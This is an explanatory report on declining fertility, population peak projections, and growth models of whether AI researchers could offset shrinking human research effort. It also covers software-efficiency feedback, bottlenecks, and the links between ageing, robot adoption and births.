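| 1 | 10 | 23 |
| 2 | 60 | 46 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 1.8 | 1.3 |

About three-quarters of the women have as many children as before, but the next generation is 62% of the size of the current one instead of 86%. A small change in behaviour therefore makes a large difference to a projection over several generations.

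Higher incomes and subsidies have not reversed the fall in fertility so far. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) uses Singapore as its test case. Fertility there fell from 1.24 to 0.87 children per woman in a decade, and the government has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026. This evidence is limited because nobody knows how many births there would have been without the earlier incentives. Still, it shows that wealth and public money together are not enough to bring fertility near replacement.

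### When world population will peak

In its 2024 revision, the United Nations projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the peak almost three decades earlier.

| Projection | Peak population (billions) | Year of peak |
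|---|---|---|
| UN 2024, central | 10.3 | 2084 |
| University of Washington | 9.5 | 2061 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | about 9 | about 2056 |
| UN 2024, low fertility | 8.95 | 2053 |

The University of Washington figure comes from The Week (2024). At the other extreme, the US Census Bureau projects 10.23 billion people in 2060, according to Vesti.az's *Человечество пересекло исторический демографический рубеж* (2026) ("Humanity has crossed a historic demographic threshold"). The UN projects 10.0 billion for the same year.

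Part of the dispute is whether world fertility has already fallen below replacement. Replacement fertility is about 2.1 births per woman in rich countries, but Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put it near 2.2 for the world, because more children die in poor countries and some countries have an unusual ratio of boys to girls at birth. The UN's central estimate of world fertility in 2026 is 2.23. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick adjusted it for recent birth counts from countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines and got no more than 2.19, just below replacement. That gap is smaller than the likely error in the data, and they warn against treating 2026 as the exact year fertility fell below replacement. Thompson notes in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that Fernández-Villaverde had earlier named 2023.

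They also compared the UN's projections with registered births in 37 countries that have more than a million people and reliable registers. Those countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than projected, a shortfall of 9.3%, which implies that the UN had expected nearly 18 million. If the figures cover a single year, the missing births are only about 1.3% of the roughly 130 million worldwide. That would lower world fertility from 2.23 to about 2.20, which is close to their estimate but far too small a drop to bring the peak forward by three decades.

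Most of the gap therefore comes from assumptions about the future. The two paths differ by about a billion people by 2060, which would take an average of about 30 million fewer births a year, more than a fifth of today's total. The UN assumes that the fall in fertility will slow. Aris reports that the UN's central projection has fertility dropping below replacement in two decades, which makes sense only if the threshold is 2.1. Falling from 2.23 to 2.1 in twenty years is a decline of about 0.0065 births per woman each year. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) puts the actual rate at 2.6 in 2007 and 2.2 in 2025, a decline of about 0.022 a year, more than three times as fast.

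Recent errors in UN projections support the lower forecasts. The UN's projection for 2100 is 700 million people lower than the one it made a decade earlier. China had 5.6 births per 1,000 people in 2025, between the UN's central projection of 6.2 and its low projection of 4.7. Wood Mackenzie also stresses that China has 9.6 million fewer people than the UN projected, but this is much weaker evidence. A difference of 0.6 births per 1,000 accounts for less than a million people a year, so most of the gap must come from different starting counts or other causes.

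South Korea's fertility has risen for two years, but only to around 0.8 children per woman. In closing remarks that Sawyer (2026) reposted in *New Paper*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect at most a small rebound as women who postponed births have them later. UN projections have been too high often enough that a population peak before 2084 looks likely. A peak as early as 2056 would also require dozens of national trends with no agreed cause to continue for another thirty years.

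Both sides agree that the population will keep growing until at least the 2050s. Large generations born when fertility was higher are still having children, so births exceed deaths for decades after fertility drops below replacement.

### What a shrinking population does to technology

The idea production function from the first section was

growth of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

where β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If research effort S grows at a steady rate n, the growth of technology A settles at λn/β. With λ = 1 (no duplication of effort) and β = 3, research effort that grows by 1% a year supports technology growth of a third of a per cent.

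Economists call such models semi-endogenous because they explain technology, but long-run growth depends on a population growth rate they take as given. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, prove that this dependence holds when research uses both money and people. A country that saves more or moves more workers into research becomes richer, but its long-run growth rate doesn't change.

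The formula no longer applies when n is negative, because it gives a negative growth rate and A can only rise in this equation. We therefore have to follow the path of technology from the start. If λ = 1, A^β increases each year by β · α · S, because its growth rate is β times that of A. This increase is proportional to that year's research effort, so the final level of technology depends on all the research that people will ever do.

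If effort starts at S₀ and shrinks at rate η, the total still to come is S₀/η. At η = 1% a year, that is as much research as 100 years at today's level. Adding it up, and writing g₀ for today's growth rate, which equals α · S₀ / A₀^β, gives

A*/A₀ = (1 + β · g₀ / η)^(1/β)

where A₀ is today's technology and A* is the ceiling. For g₀ = 1%, η = 1% and β = 3, the ceiling is the cube root of 4, or 1.59. Technology improves by about 59% in total and then stops. If capital accounts for a third of output and keeps pace with it, income grows one and a half times as fast as technology, so the average person ends up twice as rich as today, and no richer.

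The table compares this path with two others that start from the same growth rate. It shows technology as a multiple of today's.

| Years from now | Research effort grows 3% a year | Research effort stays constant | Research effort shrinks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.65 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 2.72 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
| 200 | 7.39 | 1.91 | 1.53 |
| Eventually | no limit | no limit | 1.59 |

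Over fifty years, it makes little difference whether research effort shrinks or just stops growing. Most of the loss comes from the end of that growth, which can happen without a falling population.

The result also depends on how fast the population shrinks. If a generation lasts 30 years, a decline of 1% a year corresponds to about 1.55 births per woman, which is roughly the current rate in France or the United States. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick guess at where fertility might settle in different parts of the world. Applying each of their guesses to the whole world gives these ceilings:

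| Births per woman | Where they expect it | Yearly decline | Total gain in technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | very religious societies | 0.5% | 90% |
| 1.5 | Northern Europe | 1.1% | 54% |
| 1.2 | Latin America | 1.9% | 38% |
| 1.0 | East Asia | 2.5% | 30% |

In the UN's low scenario, population falls from 8.95 billion in 2053 to 7.0 billion in 2100, an average of about 0.5% a year. The first row is therefore the closest to what might happen this century.

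Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, made this argument about population decline and built it into a fuller model. He calls the outcome an "Empty Planet", in which living standards stagnate while the population dwindles, and contrasts it with an "Expanding Cosmos", in which people and knowledge grow together. In the fuller model, parents choose how many children to have but ignore the ideas those children would give everyone else, so they have fewer than would be best for society. A government could correct this by supporting parents. But each additional person adds less to growth as knowledge accumulates and the population shrinks, so if the government waits too long, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet.

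The ceiling concerns the very distant future. At a decline of 1% a year, 8 billion people become about 1.1 billion in 200 years and 54 million in 500. Long before that, families who have more children than average would make up a growing share of the population, which could raise average fertility. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick list such changes in composition among the things that could prove them wrong.

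### How much depends on ideas getting harder to find

The usual reason for taking β to be about 3 is Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity has fallen. The journal version of their paper gives 3.1 for the United States, and Roodman's reworking gives 4.0. If g₀ and η are both 1%, the total gain is 58% with β at 3.1 and 50% with β at 4.0. With Roodman's figure of 0.8 for the whole record since 10,000 BCE, the gain is about 109%.

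Even at β = 0, where ideas get no harder to find, the gain is 172% and technology still reaches a ceiling, because shrinking research effort adds up to a finite total and so produces finite progress. If critics are right that Bloom and colleagues overstate the difficulty of finding ideas, the ceiling is considerably higher, but it remains unless existing ideas make new ones substantially easier to find.

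The equation optimistically assumes that people never lose knowledge. Le Van and colleagues let a fixed share of it become obsolete each year. At Roodman's rate of 0.1% a year, technology in the example above peaks about 37% higher than today after roughly 145 years, then declines. Tasmanians forgetting how to make bone tools is a small example of the same process. Le Van and colleagues also find that growth can swing between fast and slow periods if existing knowledge makes new ideas much harder to find, though they chose those parameters as a stress test rather than estimating them from data.

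### What could offset the decline

A larger share of people could do research. If the number of researchers rose tenfold at once, with no duplication of effort, g₀ would also rise tenfold. The ceiling would rise from 1.59 to 3.14, and technology after a century would be 2.71 times today's level, almost exactly what steady growth of 1% a year would give. This objection is therefore serious for a forecast of the next hundred years. But the share of people doing research cannot exceed 100%, and once it stops rising, the population again determines how research effort changes.

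Many talented people never had the chance to become researchers because they lacked schooling or faced discrimination. Jones counts them, along with the new researchers of China and India, among the reasons for optimism. In the equation, bringing these people into research has the same effect as raising the research share. Low fertility makes this source less dependable, since China, Thailand and Colombia now have some of the world's lowest rates and their pool of young people is shrinking. More of the untapped talent will be in Africa. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) projects that Africa's share of the world's population will rise from 19% in 2025 to 26% in 2050. Whether children there become researchers depends on schools and universities that many places don't yet have.

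According to IIASA, an Austrian research institute, the demographers Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz argue that countries can thrive with fewer births if they invest in education and productivity and adapt their pension systems. This is plausible for a single country such as South Korea, which can use ideas from everywhere, just as Kremer's Belgium could. But it doesn't solve the problem in Jones's model, which covers the whole world and so has no outside source of ideas. Better education would have to make each researcher 1% more productive every year, forever, to offset a 1% annual decline in the number of researchers.

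A smaller population also leaves more land for each person. In Kremer's formula, income per person grows at a rate equal to land's share of output times the rate at which population falls. If the share is a tenth, a population decline of 1% a year adds 0.1% a year to income per person. Income then has no ceiling, but takes about 700 years to double. Depopulation brings little further benefit through the climate, because it starts too late to meet today's climate challenges, according to *Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025).

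Research money is a more promising substitute for people. Suppose that population is constant, capital is a third of output, and a fixed share of output buys research effort directly, without any limit on the number of researchers. Output then rises with A^1.5, and so does S, which gives

growth of A ∝ A^(1.5 − β)

Technology speeds up if β is below 1.5 and slows down if it is above. Roodman's threshold is higher, about 2.6, because output in his system also funds skills. His US estimate of β is 4.0, well above both thresholds, so on recent evidence money alone would not keep growth steady.

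In practice, research money also has to be spent on hiring people. With β = 3, and with money and people counting equally in research, Le Van and colleagues' formula gives technology growth of 0.44% a year when population grows by 1% a year, compared with 0.33% if only people count. Spending strengthens the effect of population growth but does not replace it, unless the money can pay for research without more people, as it could if AI systems did research.

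## AI as a substitute for human researchers

If machines could do research, the number of researchers would depend on how many chips laboratories own and how efficiently their software uses those chips, rather than on births.

### Adding machines to research effort

The idea production function needs one change. Research effort S, which until now counted people, becomes

S = human researchers + AI systems

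with each AI system counted as the number of people who would do the same amount of research. The long-run growth rate of technology is still λ · (growth of S) / β.

With λ = 1 and β = 3 as before, if S grows by 1% a year, technology eventually grows by about 0.3% a year and takes two centuries to double. If S grows by 25% a year, which is possible for a stock of chips but not for a population, technology grows by about 8% a year and doubles every nine years.

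The faster growth would arrive gradually. If technology is growing by 1% a year when effort starts to grow by 25% a year, its growth rate takes about eight years to get halfway to 8%. After ten years technology is 33% above its starting level, compared with 10% in the slow case. AI also has to supply a large share of the effort before its growth matters much. If AI supplies 1% of S and its effort grows by 25% a year while the number of people stays constant, it takes 21 years to match human effort.

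Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that AI research effort is growing 25-fold a year. They reason that better training methods and bigger training runs cut the compute needed to run AI systems of a given ability about tenfold each year, while the chips available to run them grow 2.5-fold. At that pace, AI would go from 1% of human research effort to matching it in under a year and a half.

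The conservative scenario assumes that the current pace of growth in AI research effort won't last. Effort instead grows five-fold a year for a decade after parity with human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in total. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, technology then improves about 50-fold, which would take more than 300 years at today's rate. Fitting a hundred years' progress into a decade would need only about a 600-fold rise in total research effort.

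The result depends on the assumption that a ten-millionth AI researcher would still do useful work. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an alternative, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which progress depends on the logarithm of research effort. Technology growth then reaches 19.6% a year, a little above the 15% that they count as a tenfold speed-up, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

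It is also unclear whether AI systems would duplicate one another's work more or less than people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect less waste, because the average ability of human researchers falls as more people enter research, while copies of an AI system are all equally able. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 that found scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. Scientists who use similar tools may converge on the same questions, which would lower λ.

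### When AI improves its own software

So far the growth of AI effort has come from outside the model. It becomes endogenous when AI systems do the research that makes AI software more efficient. Let A now stand for that efficiency alone, meaning the amount of research a given chip can do, and let K be a fixed stock of chips. If AI does all the research, S = A · K, and the idea production function becomes

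growth of A = α · (A · K)^λ · A^(−β) = constant · A^(λ−β)

This is the general growth equation with a scale effect B of λ − β. Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

λ / β > 1

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies useful research effort by 2^λ. But the next doubling needs 2^β times as much effort. If λ is greater than β, the extra researchers more than make up for the extra work, and each doubling is quicker than the last. If λ is less than β, progress slows down even though AI is still improving itself.

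With the economy-wide β of about 3 and λ = 1, λ/β is about a third and the feedback dies out. But β varies by field and was only 0.2 for computer chips, so the relevant value is the one for AI software.

Researchers estimate the ratio by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort, since the two settle into the proportion λ/β when both grow steadily. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI estimates that efficiency doubles 1.33 times a year, while staff numbers at leading AI companies have doubled 1.24 times a year. Dividing one by the other gives 1.07. He also collects earlier estimates from other kinds of software:

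| Software studied | Central estimate of λ/β | Range | Length of each doubling relative to the last (if λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 115% |
| Language models and image recognition, pooled (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 96% |
| Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 89% |
| Image recognition, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 87% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 72% |
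| Several fields together | none given | 1–4 | 59–100% |

Five of the six ranges include 1 or start there, and even a ratio above 1 need not speed up progress dramatically. If the first doubling took nine months, efficiency would double 7.7 times in five years at a ratio of 1.07, compared with 6.7 times at a constant pace, and the singularity would be 17 years away. At a ratio of 1.89, it would be less than three years away.

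#### Why the estimates are so uncertain

The biggest problem is measuring efficiency. Tadepalli pools four estimates of the yearly gain, ranging from about 1.1-fold to about 3.2-fold. The highest is based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test. The lowest comes from researchers who retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They explained a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 as the product of a 2,700-fold gain from changes that help more as training runs get bigger and a 2.6-fold gain that doesn't depend on scale. The 2.6-fold gain works out to about 1.1-fold a year. Using that estimate alone, the ratio would be about 0.1.

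*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same difficulty. Compute and software improved together, so some of the progress credited to software may have needed more compute. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers might find fewer such improvements, so ratios estimated from the past decade could be too high for a future in which K is fixed.

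Estimates of the ratio also usually use the cost of training a system, but the number of AI systems working as researchers depends on the cost of running them. Tadepalli mainly uses running costs for this reason, but his price data cover only April 2024 to November 2025, and his staff figures mostly start in late 2022.

### Bottlenecks

Adding people and machines together to get S assumes that enough AI systems can replace any researcher. Tadepalli objects that this also implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do.

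The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. When σ is above 1, plentiful work on one task can largely replace scarce work on another. When it is below 1, every task is necessary. At σ = 0, the scarcest task limits output, and extra work on the others adds nothing.

If AI can do a share a of the tasks and σ is below 1, even unlimited AI effort raises research effort to at most

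1 / (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ))

times what the human researchers could do by themselves.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Most it can multiply research, σ = 0 | Most it can multiply research, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 130,000 |

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies a model of this kind to the whole economy. Machines that produce ideas could in principle lead to a singularity, but essential tasks that remain hard to improve hold back growth. These tasks take up a rising share of costs, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

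Population would matter again if some research tasks always needed people. If AI could never do more than 90% of tasks, for example, research effort would be at most a fixed multiple of human effort and would shrink as the number of researchers fell. In the earlier example, where the number of researchers fell by 1% a year, technology stopped at 1.59 times its present level. Multiplying research effort by 370 immediately and permanently would raise that limit to about 10 times the present level, but not remove it.

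Tadepalli reaches a less pessimistic conclusion from nearly the same model. AI never does every task in it, but research can still accelerate without end if the human share shrinks fast enough. That requires two things:

- AI software has to become more efficient fast enough, which is the λ/β condition above. Otherwise the fixed stock of chips gets spread thinly over more and more tasks.
- AI has to learn new tasks fast enough. Otherwise the remaining human tasks limit progress, however cheap the rest become.

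Tadepalli measures the learning of new tasks with data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to do tasks that a system completes in half of its attempts. Since 2023 that time has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates roughly 60% of the research work that people still do. This gives a ratio of 3.45 for learning new tasks, where 1 is enough, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied all the inputs over their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 random combinations.

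He warns against reading 49% as a probability. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than learning all the other inputs together would. The 60% figure comes from only 96 well-defined test tasks, and it depends on the assumption that a system which can do a task of one length can do every shorter one. Choosing a research direction may take an expert an afternoon and still be harder for AI than a month of programming.

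#### Experiments

Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. If the number of AI researchers grew but the supply of chips did not, they would compete for the computing power to run experiments.

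Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the condition changes when research needs both labour and experimental computing:

- If labour easily replaces experiments (σ above 1), the condition is still λ/β > 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, the ratio has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight in research.
- If experiments are hard to replace (σ below 1), β has to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as knowledge grows. In that case human researchers alone could cause an explosion.

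One estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing an AI system. If that is right and labour's weight equals its share of costs, the ratio would have to exceed 3 in the middle case, and none of the central estimates above does. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from changes in the relative price of labour and computing, but according to Cunningham and colleagues the results were inconclusive. Researchers may also find ways to learn more from small experiments or run large ones with less computing, which would loosen the limit without more chips.

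Many experiments outside AI research are physical. Drug trials take time, and laboratories need equipment and staff, which could limit how much AI speeds up progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics or computer science could make up for a lack of progress in medicine. They add that AI could design far better experiments, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations.

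The reply about experiments is persuasive, but the point about averages holds only if people can easily substitute the fast-improving goods for the others. Past spending suggests they can't. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) compared prices and spending for 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly shrinking share of spending, so rapid progress in them added less to overall growth over time. This has lowered growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year so far, but the effect would increase if the gap between fast and slow sectors widened.

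### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus also asked whether computers and software could replace labour in production. In his model, growth accelerates without limit if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour stays above 1 and computing keeps improving. He simulated an economy with a constant labour force, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10% more productive each year. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. Wages also grew explosively, even though almost all income went to the owners of capital.

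He then looked for signs of this process in US data up to about 2015:

| What the model predicts | What he found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Elasticity close to 1, with no reliable difference | ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | positive |
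| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Slowly falling since 1960 | negative |
| Computers and software take a rising share of capital | Rising, though not for computing equipment recently | positive |
| Productivity outside the computer industry rises, if official figures miss the gains | No broad rise | negative |

Nordhaus defined the singularity as economic growth above 20% a year, which his simulation reached when capital's share of income passed 80%. By extending the trend in that share, he estimated that it would pass 80% around 2100. The share of computers and software would take more than a century to reach a similar level.

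These tests show that no explosion was under way, but Nordhaus's projected dates for one are much weaker evidence. He extended the rise in capital's share in a straight line, although the model predicts that it will accelerate. In his own simulation, the economy also looks ordinary for decades before growth takes off. His elasticities come from a period when computers couldn't do research, and he saw no reason why the elasticity should stay constant. A technology that does whole jobs could change it.

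More recent evidence also fits his negative result on productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Spending on computing has grown much faster, and the total stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. Firms are investing as his model would predict, but the gains barely show in output so far.

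### What the models link and what they leave out

The simplest models contain only AI. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) assumes that AI improves at a constant percentage rate while people design it, because human intelligence is fixed. Once AI is as intelligent as its designers, it takes over the design work, and its growth rate becomes proportional to its own level, which is a scale effect B of 1, as in Kremer's model of population.

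He measured AI by processor speed, which he took to double every 18 months, and assumed the human brain was 100 times as fast as the best computer. On these assumptions, AI matches people after 10 years and becomes infinite 2.2 years later, around 2032. An error of a factor of ten in the brain estimate moves the date by less than five years. The choice of equation matters far more, because the singularity never comes if growth instead depends on the logarithm of AI's intelligence.

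Kendiukhov offers the dates only as an illustration, and they should be treated as one. Bloom and colleagues found that chip progress kept its pace because research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Kendiukhov's model has no equation for that effort and no β, so it treats chip progress as if a fixed number of researchers could sustain it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse link AI to research effort and technology, allowing for duplicated work and for ideas becoming harder to find. But they take the growth of chips and human researchers as given, with the number of human researchers rising by 4% a year. This is harmless over a decade, because a few per cent more or fewer people make little difference beside a ten-million-fold rise in AI effort.

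Whole-economy models also include the supply of chips. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) built GATE for the research institute Epoch AI. It combines a model of how computing power and better algorithms automate tasks with a growth model in which people choose how much output to invest. Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 comes from GATE, which allows values up to 0.83. At 0.83, AI that can do half of all tasks could raise output at most 59-fold, ten times the limit at 0.61. A modest change in σ, which nobody has measured well, can therefore determine whether the model's economy grows quickly or explosively.

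Cunningham and colleagues start with AI and add the economy step by step. In their full version, better AI raises output or a company's revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which in turn improve AI. Acceleration requires the combined strength of all these feedbacks to exceed 1, a condition that uses the same mathematics as Roodman's reduction to one variable. The feedback through revenue can therefore start an acceleration even if the feedback from AI software research is too weak to do so alone. Unlike the software feedback, it is delayed by the time needed to build chip factories and power stations. The model also works for a single company, which can buy more chips long before AI affects the world's output.

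| Model | What it explains | What the modeller supplies | Human population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendiukhov | AI's own level | human intelligence, AI's initial growth rate | absent |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | technology | growth of AI effort | researchers grow 4% a year |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency, tasks AI can do | chips | number of researchers constant |
| Nordhaus | output, capital | rate at which computing improves | labour constant or growing at a fixed rate |
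| Cunningham and colleagues, full version | AI, chips, data, output | human research labour | number of researchers constant |
| GATE | automation, investment, output | substitution between tasks | no equation for births |

None of these models explains population size. Models of the demographic transition do, but they leave out AI. Leaving out births is reasonable for a forecast of the next ten or twenty years, because nearly everyone who will do research in that time has already been born. For a forecast of a century, it is reasonable only if AI eventually takes over every essential task.

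### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

Direct measurements have started to appear. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, divided its own AI research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had taken over each one. The share of this work that Claude led under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks it counted.

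Under the bottleneck formula, unlimited AI effort on 26% of tasks raises research effort at most 2.2-fold at σ = 0.61, and only 1.35-fold at σ = 0. That agrees with Anthropic's finding that the pace of its AI progress has not doubled in a sustained way. The comparison is rough, because Claude also helps with tasks that it doesn't lead. But if the share reached 50%, the limit at σ = 0.61 would be nearly six-fold, so a slow pace in 2026 is poor evidence about the pace in later years.

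Cunningham, of METR, and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the whole feedback using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A doubling of software efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling research effort doubles efficiency, so the feedback sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. Based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, they estimate an actual gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so 4.5 points would raise research productivity by about half. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

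Even 9% may be too high. In one version of their model, the gain per point equals AI's share of research spending multiplied by a number they put between 0.15 and 0.3. A gain of 9% would mean that AI already accounts for 30–60% of spending, and a gain of 15% would mean at least half, yet they believe its share is still low. Either engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, or more capable systems help in ways this version misses.

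That share is rising quickly. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has used for skilled programmers, $600 would pay for four hours of human work a day.

Measures of activity have risen much more than measures of discovery. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code don't measure research output. METR ran a more direct test, described by The Decoder, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. Each 1% gain had taken them roughly 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed.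 METR gave six AI models the already optimised program and up to $10,000 each for computing, but their contributions were small.

AI may find the easy improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples only up to a certain height. It clears the low branches quickly, but people still have to pick the rest. This can produce a spurt of progress that ends by itself. Suppose training a system has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut the computing for that stage to zero, the whole process would become only twice as efficient.

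Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise output elsewhere. Computers can quickly check whether a program runs faster, so improving algorithms is easier to automate than most jobs. AI research could therefore accelerate for a while with little effect on the rest of the economy, and economists might still not know whether AI can replace researchers in medicine or engineering.

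The judgement that the feedback is still too weak dates from September 2026, and Tadepalli's paper, which gives the 49% figure, came out in late October. The two are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly AI helps research now, when people still do most of the work, whereas Tadepalli's conditions describe where progress would go if AI kept taking over tasks at recent rates. He found that the answer depends mostly on how fast AI becomes cheaper to run. AI companies could measure that directly, but they publish little about it or about how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI.

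## How ageing and automation affect each other, and when they can be modelled apart

To model births and AI together, a modeller needs to know whether population change speeds up automation, whether automation changes how many children people have, and how large each effect is. Factory robots provide the best evidence on both, because countries have counted them for decades.

### Older workforces and robots

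*Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) links ageing to automation through the jobs people do at different ages. Workers up to their mid-fifties do most of the manual production, while older workers are more often in offices and services. As a workforce ages, production workers become scarce and their wages rise, so machines that replace them become a better investment.

The study compared ageing with robot adoption in 60 countries. It measured ageing as the rise from 1990 to 2025 in the number of people over 55 divided by the number aged 21 to 55, and adoption as the increase in robots per thousand industrial workers from 1993 to 2014. It used forecasts to 2025 because robots last about 12 years and buyers look ahead. Countries where the ratio rose by an extra 10 percentage points added about 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of about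 three. The study's other estimates for the same countries range from about 1.1 to 2.6. Ageing alone accounts for about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption.

The causation behind this correlation could run the other way, since a country with good factory jobs attracts young immigrants. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, decades before most firms bought robots, and used only the predicted ageing to estimate the effect on robot adoption. The effect was about 8% larger than in the simple comparison.

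This method gives a causal estimate only if past birth rates affect robots solely through the age of the workforce. Galor and Weil's theory suggests another route, because parents who have fewer children educate them more, and educated workers invent more. But ageing countries produce more patents for robots and similar machines, and not for computers, software or drugs. If schooling were the cause, we would expect more patents for those too. Controlling for schooling reduces the estimate but doesn't remove it. The evidence for a causal effect on factory automation is therefore fairly strong.

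The estimate is much less useful for predicting the total number of robots. In the average OECD country, the ageing ratio rises by 31 points between 1990 and 2025. At 1.6 robots per 10 points, that is about five extra robots per thousand workers, more than the actual increase of 4.4. Taken literally, this would mean that ageing explains all of the growth and better or cheaper robots explain none of it. The proportional increases were also similar, at 5.8-fold in fast-ageing countries and 4.8-fold in slow-ageing ones. The estimate therefore helps explain which countries bought the most robots more than why robots spread at all.

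Within countries, the effect is largest in the industries where the theory predicts it will be. A 10-point rise in ageing adds about 0.25 robots per thousand workers each year in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, which employ relatively few older people, but only 0.05 in textiles. Across 722 local labour markets in the United States, the same rise increases the chance that an area has a firm that specialises in installing robots by about 6 percentage points, from an average of 20%. Without the correction for migration, this second estimate is less than a quarter as large.

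Two of the findings matter for anyone who wants to put this link into a growth model:

- Once Acemoglu and Restrepo account for the age mix, a change in the size of the population has no relationship with robot adoption. Kremer's and Roodman's models contain only the total number of people, so they have no variable through which this effect could work.
- Ageing doesn't raise imports of computers, so the robot figures are a poor guide to AI. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, ageing even lowers the wages of older workers in support jobs. If AI mainly replaces that kind of work, the same reasoning predicts that ageing would make AI slightly less attractive to firms.

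### Robots and births

*Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2021) studied the effect of automation on births, using survey data on people aged 16 to 50 in 741 American local labour markets from 2005 to 2016. It estimated each area's exposure to robots from the area's past mix of industries and the nationwide spread of robots in each industry. Because American firms might buy robots for reasons that also affect families, the study relied on the part of that spread predicted by robot adoption in Europe.

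An area with one standard deviation more exposure to robots, or about 1.9 extra robots per thousand workers, had a 12% lower birth rate among married women and a 15% higher one among unmarried women. The overall birth rate did not change. About four in ten American births in those years were to unmarried mothers, so if the number of married women stays the same, the total effect is 0.6 × (−12%) + 0.4 × 15%, or about −1%.

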